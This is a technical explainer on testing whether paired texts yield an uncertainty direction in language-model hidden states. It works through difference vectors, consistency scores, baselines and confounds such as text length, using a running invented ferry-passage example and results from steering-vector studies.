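# Checking whether paired data isolates uncertainty: difference vectors and concept erasure

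## Paired data about uncertainty and what it means to isolate it

Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to judge how much to trust a language model's answer. Some methods use the model's output words or probabilities. Others use its internal activity, and many of those depend on paired data, where each pair has one text that should leave the model uncertain and one that should not, and the two are otherwise alike. Researchers subtract the model's internal state on the certain text from its state on the uncertain one, average the differences over many pairs, and treat the average as an "uncertainty direction".

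The average difference between paired texts isolates uncertainty only if the texts in each pair are alike in everything else. If the uncertain texts are also shorter, the average includes the effect of length. To test for this problem, one can check whether the differences from separate pairs agree in direction, and whether uncertainty is still readable after erasing a suspected confound.

### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

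A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a hidden state, a vector of typically thousands of numbers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) show how much the position matters in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They could raise or lower the confidence that Gemma 3 27B reported by adding a vector at the newline just after its answer, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25, but adding a vector one token later had no effect. So a claim about "the hidden state" is always about one layer and one token. For questions, researchers usually use the hidden state at or just after the end of the prompt, where the model has processed all of the text.

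A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gives a typical procedure, which standardises the states, keeps the 256 directions along which they vary most, fits a logistic regression and scores it on kinds of problem that were absent from training. The last step matters because a probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred examples can fit nearly any labelling of its training set.

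The usual metric for a two-class probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which helps when the best threshold varies between datasets.

### From pairs to a direction

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses about the simplest pairs possible. It puts each of a hundred subjects into a template with two different endings, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and uses the mean difference between the hidden states as an emotion direction.

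For uncertainty, let $h_i^+$ be the hidden state of the uncertain member of pair $i$ and $h_i^-$ that of the certain member. The difference vector of the pair and the mean difference over $N$ pairs are

$$d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i .$$

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) computes $\bar d$ from ambiguous sentences and their clarified rewrites, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". The score for a new text is the dot product of its hidden state and the unit vector $\bar d / \lVert \bar d \rVert$.

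A difference of means is cruder than a trained probe, but one reason to use it is that it generalizes better to new datasets. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) compared it with a logistic-regression probe at detecting questions that a passage does not answer. Within a single dataset, the probe did slightly better, catching 87% of the unanswerable questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 83.6% for the difference of means. On datasets that neither method had seen, the share caught fell by an average of 30.2% for the probe and 7.4% for the difference of means.

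### Four things that go by the name of uncertainty

A model may be uncertain because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) target this case with fully specified questions that have one correct answer, so any uncertainty must come from the model's own limits. Pairs for this kind of uncertainty are hard to write because a fact missing from one model may be present in another. Nikas and colleagues therefore studied ambiguity instead, where the same sentences can be used for any model.

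The input may also be ambiguous or unanswerable. Goloburda and colleagues made such questions from the well-formed ones by replacing specific names with vague expressions until human annotators agreed that nobody could answer without asking for clarification. The passages without answers that Lavi and colleagues used also belong in this category. Ambiguity is not always easy to separate from missing knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the set of answers that are correct in the world from the set that a given model can produce. If a question has two correct answers but a model can produce only one of them, the model may have no choice to make.

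Hedging is the use of wording such as "might", "probably" or "if I recall correctly". It is the easiest of the four to see but a poor guide to the others. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with the thing asked about removed, and had two people code the hedges in the answers. They found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers, and the coded wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Wrong answers to the stripped questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to the full ones (27.3% against 22.3%, a gap that chance could explain). *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found hedges more informative when they did appear. A Qwen model's claims from memory were right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or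 "possibly", but 67% of its answers contained no such wording.

Uncertainty can also mean that the answer is likely to be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues define confidence as the model's estimate that its answer is correct. They checked that no answers in their data contained hedging language, to rule out a confidence direction that only represented words like "maybe". Likely error and missing knowledge can each occur without the other. A model can hold a false belief firmly, and *Don't Pick a Winner* points out that one wrong answer does not show that the knowledge is absent, since another prompt or sample may bring it out. Unanswerable input does not always lead to error either. When the models in the study by Sadi and colleagues did answer a question with its referent missing, they still gave the expected answer 48% of the time.

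These distinctions affect how well uncertainty can be estimated. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 estimation methods by how well each one picks out the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is ideal. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.611 when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, but 0.262 on questions with several acceptable answers. Every other method also scored lower on those questions, where a model may be uncertain about which of several correct answers to give. This is arguably a fifth sense of uncertainty, and few people would want an uncertainty direction to respond to it.

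Whether a model's hidden states represent the four senses separately is still a fairly open question. Nikas and colleagues state that they did not contrast ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty. "Isolating uncertainty" has no definite meaning until the person building the pairs defines "uncertainty".

### A running example

Suppose an invented passage reads "The ferry Marlin links the two harbours all year. The company bought it in 1987. It carries forty cars." and is followed by the question "In what year did the company buy the Marlin?" This is the certain member of the pair. The uncertain member is identical except that the middle sentence is deleted. Several hundred pairs can be built this way, about recipes, court cases, football clubs and other topics, each time by deleting the one sentence that holds the answer.

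Uncertainty here means that the question can't be answered from the input. The ferry is fictional because the model might have learned the date for a famous ship in training, and the deletion would then create little or no uncertainty. RepliQA, one of the datasets that Lavi and colleagues used, avoids the same problem by using documents that do not appear on the web.

In each of these pairs, both members have the same question and the same final token, where one would read the hidden state. But the uncertain member is always shorter, so a direction that responds only to how much text came before that token would sort every pair correctly.

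### Splitting a difference vector into parts

It helps to write each difference vector as a sum:

$$d_i = u + n + e_i .$$

Here $u$ is the effect of uncertainty that all pairs share, and $n$ is the nuisance part, the effect of anything else that differs in the same way in every pair. In the ferry data, $n$ is mostly the effect of length. The remainder, $e_i$, is specific to pair $i$. It averages to zero over all the pairs one could have written, because any non-zero average is by definition part of $u$ or $n$.

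In the ferry pair, $e_i$ includes whatever trace "bought" and "1987" leave at the last token. Merin built prompts that differ in a single token and found that every token he varied left a trace at the end of the prompt. In Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers several times, a probe could identify which colour word had appeared in an irrelevant earlier sentence with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, where guessing would give 0.10. So deleting a whole sentence changes more than whether the question can be answered.

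But $e_i$ also includes variation in uncertainty itself, which is not contamination. The deletion creates less uncertainty in passages where the model can partly guess the answer than in passages where it can't.

Paired data isolates uncertainty when $n$ is so short compared with $u$ that $u + n$ points almost exactly where $u$ does. The condition does not involve the $e_i$ because averaging over enough pairs makes their contribution small. For example, suppose $u$ has length 3, each $e_i$ has length 10, and all the parts are at right angles to one another, which is roughly true of unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions. Averaging $N$ pairs shrinks the contribution of the $e_i$ to a length of about $10/\sqrt N$ but leaves $n$ unchanged. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the mean difference and $u$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

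| | 100 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| no nuisance ($n = 0$) | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| nuisance of length 4 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

As the amount of data grows, the mean difference converges to $u$ if there is no nuisance, but to $u + n$, about 53 degrees from $u$, if there is one.

Checking whether the difference vectors agree with each other measures how large the $e_i$ are relative to $u + n$. It cannot detect $n$, because $n$ makes the pairs agree. In the clean case, with $n = 0$ and each $e_i$ of length 10, two difference vectors have a cosine of only about 0.08, although the average over 10,000 pairs points almost exactly along $u$. With a nuisance of length 4 and each $e_i$ of length 1, the cosine is about 0.96, yet every difference vector points more towards text length than towards uncertainty. The differences determine only the sum $u + n$, and any split of that sum fits them equally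 well. Detecting $n$ therefore takes other information, either a measurement of the suspected nuisance or texts in which length varies while answerability does not.

Both faults can distort a published number. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, wrote matched prompts for several kinds of uncertainty. In one pair about the cost of a shipment, a charge "was never recorded" in one version and "was 85 pounds" in the other. The mean differences for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence had pairwise cosines of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65. These may well be three related but distinct forms of uncertainty. However, leftover $e_i$ could have lowered the cosines, since each direction comes from only twelve pairs, and a nuisance common to all three sets could have raised them.

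### What pairing cancels, and what it leaves

Both members of the ferry pair are about a ferry, so the topic contributes equally to $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, and the subtraction removes its contribution. This is the main reason to use pairs, and the gain can be large. Merin took families of prompts that differed only in one digit and subtracted each family's average state. For a family of two, this leaves plus or minus half the difference vector. After the subtraction, a probe decoded the digit at the end of the prompt with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three of the four models he tested. The accuracy was 0.12 to 0.27 for a probe given one prompt at a time, with the variation between questions still present.

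The subtraction cancels only the main effect of topic, the part that is the same whether or not the text is uncertain. If a missing date in a court case moves the hidden state differently from a missing date in a recipe, the subtraction leaves that interaction between topic and uncertainty in $e_i$.

It would be natural to conclude that the pairing is what keeps topic out of the mean difference. It isn't, at least not directly. Shuffle the certain members at random, so that the ferry text without its date now meets the court case with its date intact, and let $\pi(i)$ be the new partner of text $i$. Then

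$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl(h_i^+ - h_{\pi(i)}^-\bigr) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i^- = \bar d ,$$

because a shuffle changes the order of a sum and leaves its total alone. The mean difference is the same vector as before, down to the last digit.

Re-pairing does change the individual differences. Each becomes $d_i + (h_i^- - h_{\pi(i)}^-)$, the old difference plus the gap between the certain texts of two unrelated pairs, such as one about a ferry and one about a court case. These extra terms add up to zero over the dataset but can be large individually. Their effect shows up in the scatter of the difference vectors, defined as their mean squared distance from $\bar d$. For the true pairs, the scatter equals $V^+ + V^- - 2C$, where $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the scatter of the uncertain and the certain hidden states around their own averages, and $C$ is the covariance between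 partners, summed over coordinates. Under random re-pairing this covariance averages to zero, so the expected scatter rises by $2C$. Partners that share a topic have similar hidden states, which makes $C$ positive and often large.

So a random shuffle can destroy the agreement between difference vectors without changing $u + n$. Balanced topics are enough to keep topic out of the mean, and the two sets are balanced because each passage appears once among the uncertain texts and once among the certain ones. Lavi and colleagues work without pairs and subtract the average over answerable examples from the average over unanswerable ones. In two of their four datasets, the unanswerable examples have a similar but unhelpful paragraph in place of the right one, which keeps the topics roughly balanced.

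Balance is much harder to get for the sense of uncertainty that concerns wrong answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) uses the difference between the mean hidden states of correct and incorrect samples as a baseline. The questions a model gets wrong may well be harder and more obscure than the ones it gets right, and any such difference would become part of the baseline direction. The baseline did worse than directions built from contrasting instructions such as "be honest" and "be a liar", but the comparison does not show that the mix of questions was the reason.

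Once the texts are written, the mean difference doesn't depend on which text is paired with which. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's output, from matched word lists. It notes the same equivalence but keeps the pair-level differences so that researchers can inspect the quality of each pair. It also warns that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that the resulting direction may encode those differences instead. Pairing doesn't remove them, because they have the same sign in every pair and so remain after subtraction and averaging. To control for length, *AutoLexSteer* first discards every pair whose two lists differ by more than two tokens, a rule that would discard all of the ferry data.

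## Measuring whether the difference vectors agree

A mean difference can come from pairs that all shift the hidden state in the same direction, or from pairs whose shifts have almost nothing in common. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the consistency of the individual difference vectors, which is how closely their directions agree.

### From texts to comparable differences

The measurement starts by saving the hidden states of both members of every pair at one token, usually at every layer. Subtracting one member's hidden state from the other's gives one difference vector per pair and layer.

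To choose a layer, Nikas and colleagues compute a candidate direction at every layer, separately for each category of ambiguity, and pick among the candidates using validation examples. They considered fewer than 15 validation examples too few for this. A vector from an unusual layer can also have an unusual direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors for one prompt cue from several question sets, using Gemma-3 12B. The vectors from GPQA, from MMLU and from the pooled data had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.91. The BBH vector, selected from layer 3, aligned with none of them. Its layer and its questions both differed from the others', so the comparison can't establish which caused the mismatch.

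Choosing the layer with the highest agreement and then reporting agreement on the same pairs overstates it, because that layer scored highest partly by luck. A held-out split avoids this. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) used 40% of each dataset to compute the direction, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test. It is safer to split by topic or template than by pair, as Merin did. Ten ferry passages written in the same sentence frame will produce similar differences, and if some of them fall on each side of the split, the held-out pairs are not really new. For the same reason, it makes sense to leave out cosines between pairs that share a template.

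There are also two kinds of normalisation to decide on. The first divides each difference by its length to give a unit vector $v_i = d_i / \lVert d_i \rVert$, so that every pair counts equally. In the ordinary mean difference, longer vectors count for more. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) build a concept direction by summing these unit vectors. They justify this by treating the vectors as draws from a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere.

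The other kind divides each coordinate of the hidden state by its standard deviation, estimated on the training pairs. In many models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest and can nearly determine a cosine. If consistency changes a lot after this rescaling, it probably depended on those few coordinates.

### Scores for agreement

The usual score is the mean pairwise cosine,

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j ,$$

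which is 1 when all differences point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, proposed the same quantity for word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words) under the name "offset concentration score".

One can get $\bar c$ without computing every cosine. Let $R$, the resultant length, be the length of the average unit vector:

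$$R = \Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{N} \sum_i v_i \Bigr\rVert, \qquad \bar c = \frac{N R^2 - 1}{N - 1} .$$

The identity comes from squaring the sum of the unit vectors. The square equals $N^2R^2$, and it expands into $N$ dot products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and $N(N-1)$ dot products of different vectors, which average $\bar c$. Because of the $N$ products equal to 1, $R$ is about $1/\sqrt N$ even when the differences are unrelated, which is 0.29 for twelve pairs and 0.06 for 250. Values of $R$ are therefore not comparable between datasets of different sizes, whereas $\bar c$ already corrects for this.

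A third score is the cosine between each difference and the mean of the others. Leaving the pair itself out of the mean matters for small datasets. With twelve unrelated differences, the average cosine is about 0.29 to the full mean and about 0 when the pair is left out. In a large dataset, the average cosine to the mean is roughly $\sqrt{\bar c}$, so a score of 0.5 in one paper and a mean pairwise cosine of 0.25 in another may come from equally consistent data. This score has the advantage of giving one number per pair. A pair with a clearly negative cosine is worth reading by hand, since its labels may be swapped or its edit may have failed.

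One can also stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values. The first singular value corresponds to the direction along which the differences have the largest total squared projection, and its share is its square divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The share ignores sign, so if half the differences point one way along an axis and the other half point the opposite way, it is 1 even though $\bar c$ is slightly below 0. For unit vectors, the share is at least $R^2$. When it is much larger, the differences have a strong common axis but differ in which way they point along it.

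The matrix should not be centred first, because principal component analysis (PCA) normally subtracts the mean from its input, and here the mean is the shared direction one is looking for. Subtracting within pairs, however, seems to matter. When *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* ran PCA on the states for "be honest" alone, or for "be a liar" alone, instead of on their differences, its uncertainty estimates got much worse.

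The last score, sign agreement, is the fraction of held-out pairs with $w \cdot d_i > 0$, where $w$ is a direction fitted on the other pairs. This is the accuracy of using $w$ to identify the uncertain member of each pair, so chance is 50%.

### A low cosine with a clear signal

These scores can disagree sharply. Write the part that all differences share as $s = u + n$, the effect of uncertainty plus any nuisance. Suppose $s$ has length 3 and the pair-specific parts $e_i$ have a total variance of 27, meaning that their squared length averages 27. A difference vector then has an average squared length of $9 + 27 = 36$. The dot product of two differences averages 9, because their pair-specific parts are unrelated, so

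$$\bar c \approx \frac{9}{36} = 0.25 .$$

This corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees between typical differences, which looks like poor agreement.

Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 2 7B, and the scatter is spread evenly over them. The variance along any one direction is $27/4096 \approx 0.0066$, a standard deviation of about 0.08. Along the shared direction, the differences therefore have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.08, so sign agreement is practically 100%. Almost all of the scatter is perpendicular to the shared direction, so it lowers the cosine without affecting the sign. Having to estimate the shared direction changes little. With 100 pairs, the estimate is about 10 degrees off, and the differences for new pairs still project to about 2.96 on average.

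Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the scatter along the shared direction may be larger than if it were spread evenly. In the table, the scatter is assumed to be normally distributed with a total variance of 27, and only the fraction of that variance along the shared direction changes.

| Share of the scatter along the shared direction | Spread along it | Sign agreement | Mean pairwise cosine |
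|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4,096 (even spread) | 0.08 | nearly 100% | 0.25 |
| 24/4,096 | 0.40 | nearly 100% | 0.25 |
| one tenth | 1.6 | 97% | 0.23 |
| one third | 3.0 | 84% | 0.20 |

The cosine hardly responds to a change that takes sign agreement from near certainty to 84%. One therefore needs both numbers.

The figure of 24 comes from Merin's measurements of how much the hidden state varies between questions along the directions in which changing a single digit moves it. The variance along these directions was 6.5 to 11.7 times the average over all dimensions in Ouro-1.4B and 15 to 24 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is variation between questions, not scatter between differences, but it gives some idea of how uneven hidden states are. In the example, even a factor of 24 would do no harm. Good data should also show some scatter along the shared direction, because uncertainty itself varies between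 pairs.

### Telling pairs apart is easier than scoring single texts

Sign agreement requires both members of a pair, but a new text to be scored has no partner to subtract. Suppose uncertainty shifts the hidden states by 3 along the shared direction, while topic spreads them with a standard deviation of 5 among both uncertain and certain texts. Subtracting within pairs removes the spread due to topic, so sign agreement stays near 100%. But the AUROC for single texts is only about 0.66, because the shift is small compared with the differences between topics.

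Merin's digit experiment is an example of this gap. A probe could read the changed digit reliably only after he had subtracted each family's average state. To test whether the ordinary probe just needed more examples, he also trained it on up to 45,249 different questions. Its best accuracy was 0.31 in Ouro-2.6B and 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.79 and 0.86 for minimal pairs on the same test questions.

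The family average uses ten variants of each question, one per digit, which provide more information than a pair does. When Merin subtracted a single variant instead, which is closer to an ordinary difference vector, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 across the four models. That is lower than with the full family but still far above the ordinary probe.

So if a probe fails to find uncertainty in single texts, the hidden states may still contain it. Conversely, a readable signal may not affect the model's answer. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". From layer 12 on, the unnamed country was readable at the last token with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy. Yet replacing the entire hidden state at that token with the state from a prompt about another country did not change the answer at any tested layer up to layer 20. Difference vectors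 can therefore agree perfectly even when they reflect a signal that the model does not use at that position.

### Random sign flips

A consistency score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline comes from reversing each difference vector with probability one half, recomputing $\bar c$, and repeating this many times. If the uncertain member of a pair did not differ systematically from the other, the real labels would be one more random pattern of signs. The p-value is the share of patterns that score at least as high as the real one. With twelve pairs, as in each category of *U-Space* by Braun and colleagues, there are only 4,096 patterns, so one can try them all. Reversing every sign at once leaves $\bar c$ unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 4,096, or 1 in 2,048.

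A p-value can be small even when most pairs do not agree strongly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applied a sign-flip test to the difference between two training conditions over 75 clusters of test items. The p-value was about 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 random flips can give, although the difference was positive in only 69% of the clusters.

Sign flips do not work for the share of the first singular value, because flipping the sign of a matrix row leaves the singular values unchanged. They also do not rule out nuisances such as text length.

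### Random re-pairing

Another comparison keeps the labels but pairs each uncertain text with a random certain text. As the previous section showed, this leaves the mean difference unchanged and increases the scatter. In the example, if re-pairing raises the total variance of the scatter from 27 to 441, the mean pairwise cosine falls from 0.25 to about 0.02.

The similarity between offsets does not fall to zero when the pairs are shuffled, and Fournier and colleagues explain why with country names and capitals. If countries occupy one region of the embedding space and capitals another, then the vector from France to Beijing points in roughly the same direction as the vector from China to Paris, even though both pairs are wrong. To test whether the correct pairs agree any better, they shuffle the pairs 50 times and each time compute an AUC (the same as AUROC) for distinguishing the cosines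 between true offsets from the cosines between shuffled ones. They call the average of the 50 values the pairing consistency score. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairs agree no better than shuffled ones.

Fournier and colleagues argue that this score, rather than the raw cosine, is the right measure of a relation such as "capital of". That is convincing for capitals, since the vector from France should lead to Paris in particular. The argument applies only partly to uncertainty, because the uncertain ferry text does not have to lead to one specific certain text, and an uncertainty direction is supposed to be a common offset between the two groups. So a large drop under re-pairing shows that partners are well matched in topic and other content. If there is no drop, the pairing removed nothing, but the direction may still be good.

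When texts are re-paired, sign agreement averaged over all possible partners equals AUROC. In the example, re-pairing would lower sign agreement from nearly 100% to the 66% found for single texts.

### Edits that leave uncertainty alone

Flips and re-pairing both reuse the original texts, so neither can show whether any edit at all would have produced the same agreement. Testing this requires new pairs in which the wording changes but the uncertainty does not. In the ferry passage, one could delete "It carries forty cars." and keep the sentence with the date. The question is still answerable, and the passage is shortened by about as much as in the original pair. One then computes the same scores for these neutral pairs, along with the cosine between their mean difference and the original one. If the neutral pairs are as consistent as the real ones, high consistency is not evidence that the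 differences capture uncertainty. If the two mean differences also point the same way, the supposed uncertainty direction is largely an effect of deleting a sentence.

Merin ran a comparison of this kind for his digits. Instead of changing the digit, he either replaced it with one of ten random words or added one of ten random noise vectors to its embedding. He used the same ten words and the same ten vectors in every family. The table shows each probe's accuracy in classifying which of the ten changes he had made, over the tested layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Guessing would give 0.10.

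| Change | Probe with the family average removed | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| a different digit | 0.75–0.98 | 0.12–0.14 |
| a random word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.24–0.74 |
| random noise | 0.76–0.99 | 0.11–0.15 |

The noise had no meaning, but it was about as readable as the digit once the family average was removed. A fixed change to the input can shift the hidden state in a similar way across questions, whether or not the change means anything. If every uncertain text in a dataset contains the same phrase, such as "was never recorded", we should therefore expect high agreement among the pairs even if the phrase's meaning had no effect on the model.

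The comparison also helped explain why the ordinary probe had failed. The digit left a much smaller trace in the state than the random words did, though both moved it along directions where questions vary about as much for other reasons. The variance along the random-word and noise directions was 0.89 and 1.07 times the variance along the digit directions, and directions fitted after shuffling the digit labels within each family had similar variance. In Ouro-2.6B, the random words moved the state along directions with only 0.34 times the digit's variance, so they were easier to read both because their trace was larger and because there was less other variation to obscure it.

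### Evidence from steering vectors

The most direct evidence that consistency matters comes from research on steering vectors, which tests whether adding the mean difference changes a model's behaviour as intended. This test does not depend on the training pairs. The studies cover many behaviours, such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger one later, but they were not designed to test uncertainty data.

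In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that steering often failed on individual inputs even when it worked on average. They tested steering vectors on 40 datasets of two-choice questions with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. In several datasets, adding the vector shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs. Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which suggested that its success depended more on the dataset than on the model.

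In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared the difference vectors within each of 36 such datasets, using Llama 2 7B. They computed each steering vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts. Both members of a pair had the same question, but one was followed by the answer that matched the behaviour and the other by the answer that did not. In datasets with a higher mean cosine similarity between difference vectors, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer prompts the wrong way. The share of prompts that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and from 29% to 43% across seven ways of writing the training prompts.

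*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, allows a rough estimate of how consistent these datasets were. It divides the length of each difference by the length of the mean difference. If all differences in a dataset are equally long, this ratio equals $1/R$. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, which implies mean pairwise cosines of about 0.25 and below 0.06. Even the most steerable datasets were therefore only about as consistent as the worked example.

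These values are not suitable thresholds for uncertainty data. In the steering datasets, the matching answer is "A" for some questions and "B" for others, so each difference vector includes the effect of switching from one letter to the other. When the letters are balanced, the switches in opposite directions cancel in the mean, but they still lower the cosines. The ferry pairs end in the same token, so this effect doesn't lower their cosines, and a cosine of 0.25 would be weaker evidence of agreement there.

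Braun found that vectors steered better in datasets whose differences were more consistent, but rewriting the prompts to raise consistency did not clearly improve steering. Braun added an instruction encouraging the behaviour to one member of each pair and an instruction discouraging it to the other, which made the differences agree much more closely. With these instructions and no answer letter, the mean of only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the mean of all 500 in most datasets. Yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the rest. The likely explanation is that the instructions were the same in every pair of a dataset, and repeated text makes differences agree whatever its effect on behaviour. Braun tested every vector on the plain question format, however, which may have favoured vectors built from that format. The prompt types also gave quite different directions for the same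 behaviour, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86.

In Braun's thesis, logistic regression separated the two classes with little overlap, even in the datasets that steered worst. This is only weak evidence that a behaviour can be easy to decode when its difference vectors have low cosines, because Braun fitted and scored the classifier on the same 1,000 hidden states. A linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

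### How many pairs the mean difference needs

Braun also measured how many pairs the mean difference vector needs to stabilize. For each of the 36 datasets, Braun took the mean of 500 difference vectors as a reference, drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, and computed the cosine between each subset's mean and the reference. The cosine was above 0.9 for most datasets with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. More steerable datasets needed fewer pairs to reach these values.

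A stable mean is a much weaker property than consistent differences. If the shared part and the scatter behave as in the worked example, the mean of $m$ pairs has an expected cosine with the true shared direction of about

$$\left( 1 + \frac{1 - \bar c}{m\,\bar c} \right)^{-1/2} .$$

For $\bar c = 0.25$ and 100 pairs, this is 0.985. In the thesis, the reference also includes the subset, which raises the cosine slightly further. With this overlap, a mean pairwise cosine of only about 0.03 is enough to pass 0.9 with 100 pairs, so the average can be stable even when the individual differences barely agree.

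With few pairs, the same formula gives a less accurate estimate of the direction. For the twelve pairs per category in *U-Space*, the estimated direction would have a cosine of 0.89 with the true one if the mean pairwise cosine were 0.25, and 0.76 if it were 0.1. When two estimated directions are compared, these cosines multiply, so at a mean pairwise cosine of 0.1, two categories with exactly the same underlying direction would appear to have a cosine of about 0.57. That is within the range of the published cosines between the *U-Space* categories, so whether those cosines indicate three directions or one depends on how consistent the pairs in each category are.

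## Why a consistent direction may not be uncertainty

Any change that all the pairs share, including a nuisance such as the shorter text in the ferry data, can make their difference vectors agree. The vectors can therefore be equally consistent whether the uncertainty direction is good or poor.

### Equal consistency from a different mixture

In the earlier worked example, the shared part $s = u + n$ had a norm (the length of a vector) of 3 and the pair-specific parts had a total variance of 27, which gave a mean pairwise cosine of 0.25. The calculation did not depend on what $s$ was made of. Suppose now that uncertainty contributes a vector $u$ of norm 1, and text length contributes a vector $n$ of norm $\sqrt 8$, about 2.83, at right angles to it. The norm of $s$ is still $\sqrt{1 + 8} = 3$, so the consistency is the same:

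$$\bar c \approx \frac{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2 + 27} = \frac{1 + 8}{36} = 0.25 .$$

But the mean difference, which approaches $s$ as the number of pairs grows, has a cosine of only 1/3 with uncertainty:

$$\cos(s, u) = \frac{u \cdot (u + n)}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert} = \frac{1}{1 \cdot 3} = \frac{1}{3} .$$

This is an angle of about 71 degrees. On new texts, such a direction would mostly measure length. Removing the answer from a passage without changing its length would raise the passage's score by 1/3. Keeping the answer but shortening the passage by as much as in the training pairs would raise it by 8/3, eight times as much. A short passage that contains the answer would therefore tend to score higher than a longer one that doesn't.

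Sign agreement, random sign flips and extra pairs would not reveal the problem, because they all respond to $s$ as a whole.

Removing the direction of $n$ from every hidden state would leave $u$ as the only shared part. With 100 pairs, the mean difference would then have an expected cosine of about 0.89 with uncertainty, up from 0.33 before the removal, even though the mean pairwise cosine would fall to $1/(1 + 27)$, or about 0.04.

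### Nuisances that change in every pair, and nuisances that change at random

Research on truth has dealt with a nuisance that changes in every pair. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that look for truth in hidden states without labels. For each claim, they wrote one prompt ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and took the hidden state at the last token. They expected most of the difference between the two states to come from the last token, not from whether the claim was true, so they subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. This subtracts the mean difference from every difference vector.

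The subtraction does not remove the effect of truth, because "Yes" is the right answer for some claims and the wrong one for others, so the sign of that effect varies across pairs. The effect of uncertainty has the same sign in every pair, so subtracting the mean difference would remove $u$ along with $n$.

Even after the subtraction, unsupervised methods often found something other than truth. One of them, PCA, takes the direction along which the differences vary most. Another, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe to give confident and opposite predictions for the two members of a pair. Canavan and colleagues applied these and other methods to Llama 3.1 8B, using maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. They picked one solution at random and gave it extra punctuation, rewrote it in the past or future tense, or added a character to the prompt who agreed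 with it. Because the choice was random, these features were unrelated to correctness, but the most salient ones made the methods worse at identifying the correct solution.

A similar problem appeared in data with two natural features. On statements from a fact-checking website, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. On comments from a news site, most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about a different feature.

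A mean difference based on labels is less fragile than this. If half the uncertain texts and half the certain ones have extra punctuation, the effect of punctuation averages out, however strong it is. A nuisance feature can distort the mean difference only if it tends to change in the same way whenever uncertainty does. Topic, sentiment, length and hedging words can all do this, but they get into the data in different ways.

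### Topic

Pairing removes the main effect of topic but not its interaction with uncertainty. If three quarters of the passages are court cases, the mean difference will be weighted towards the effect of missing information in court cases. It may work less well on recipes, even though the uncertain and certain texts have the same mix of topics.

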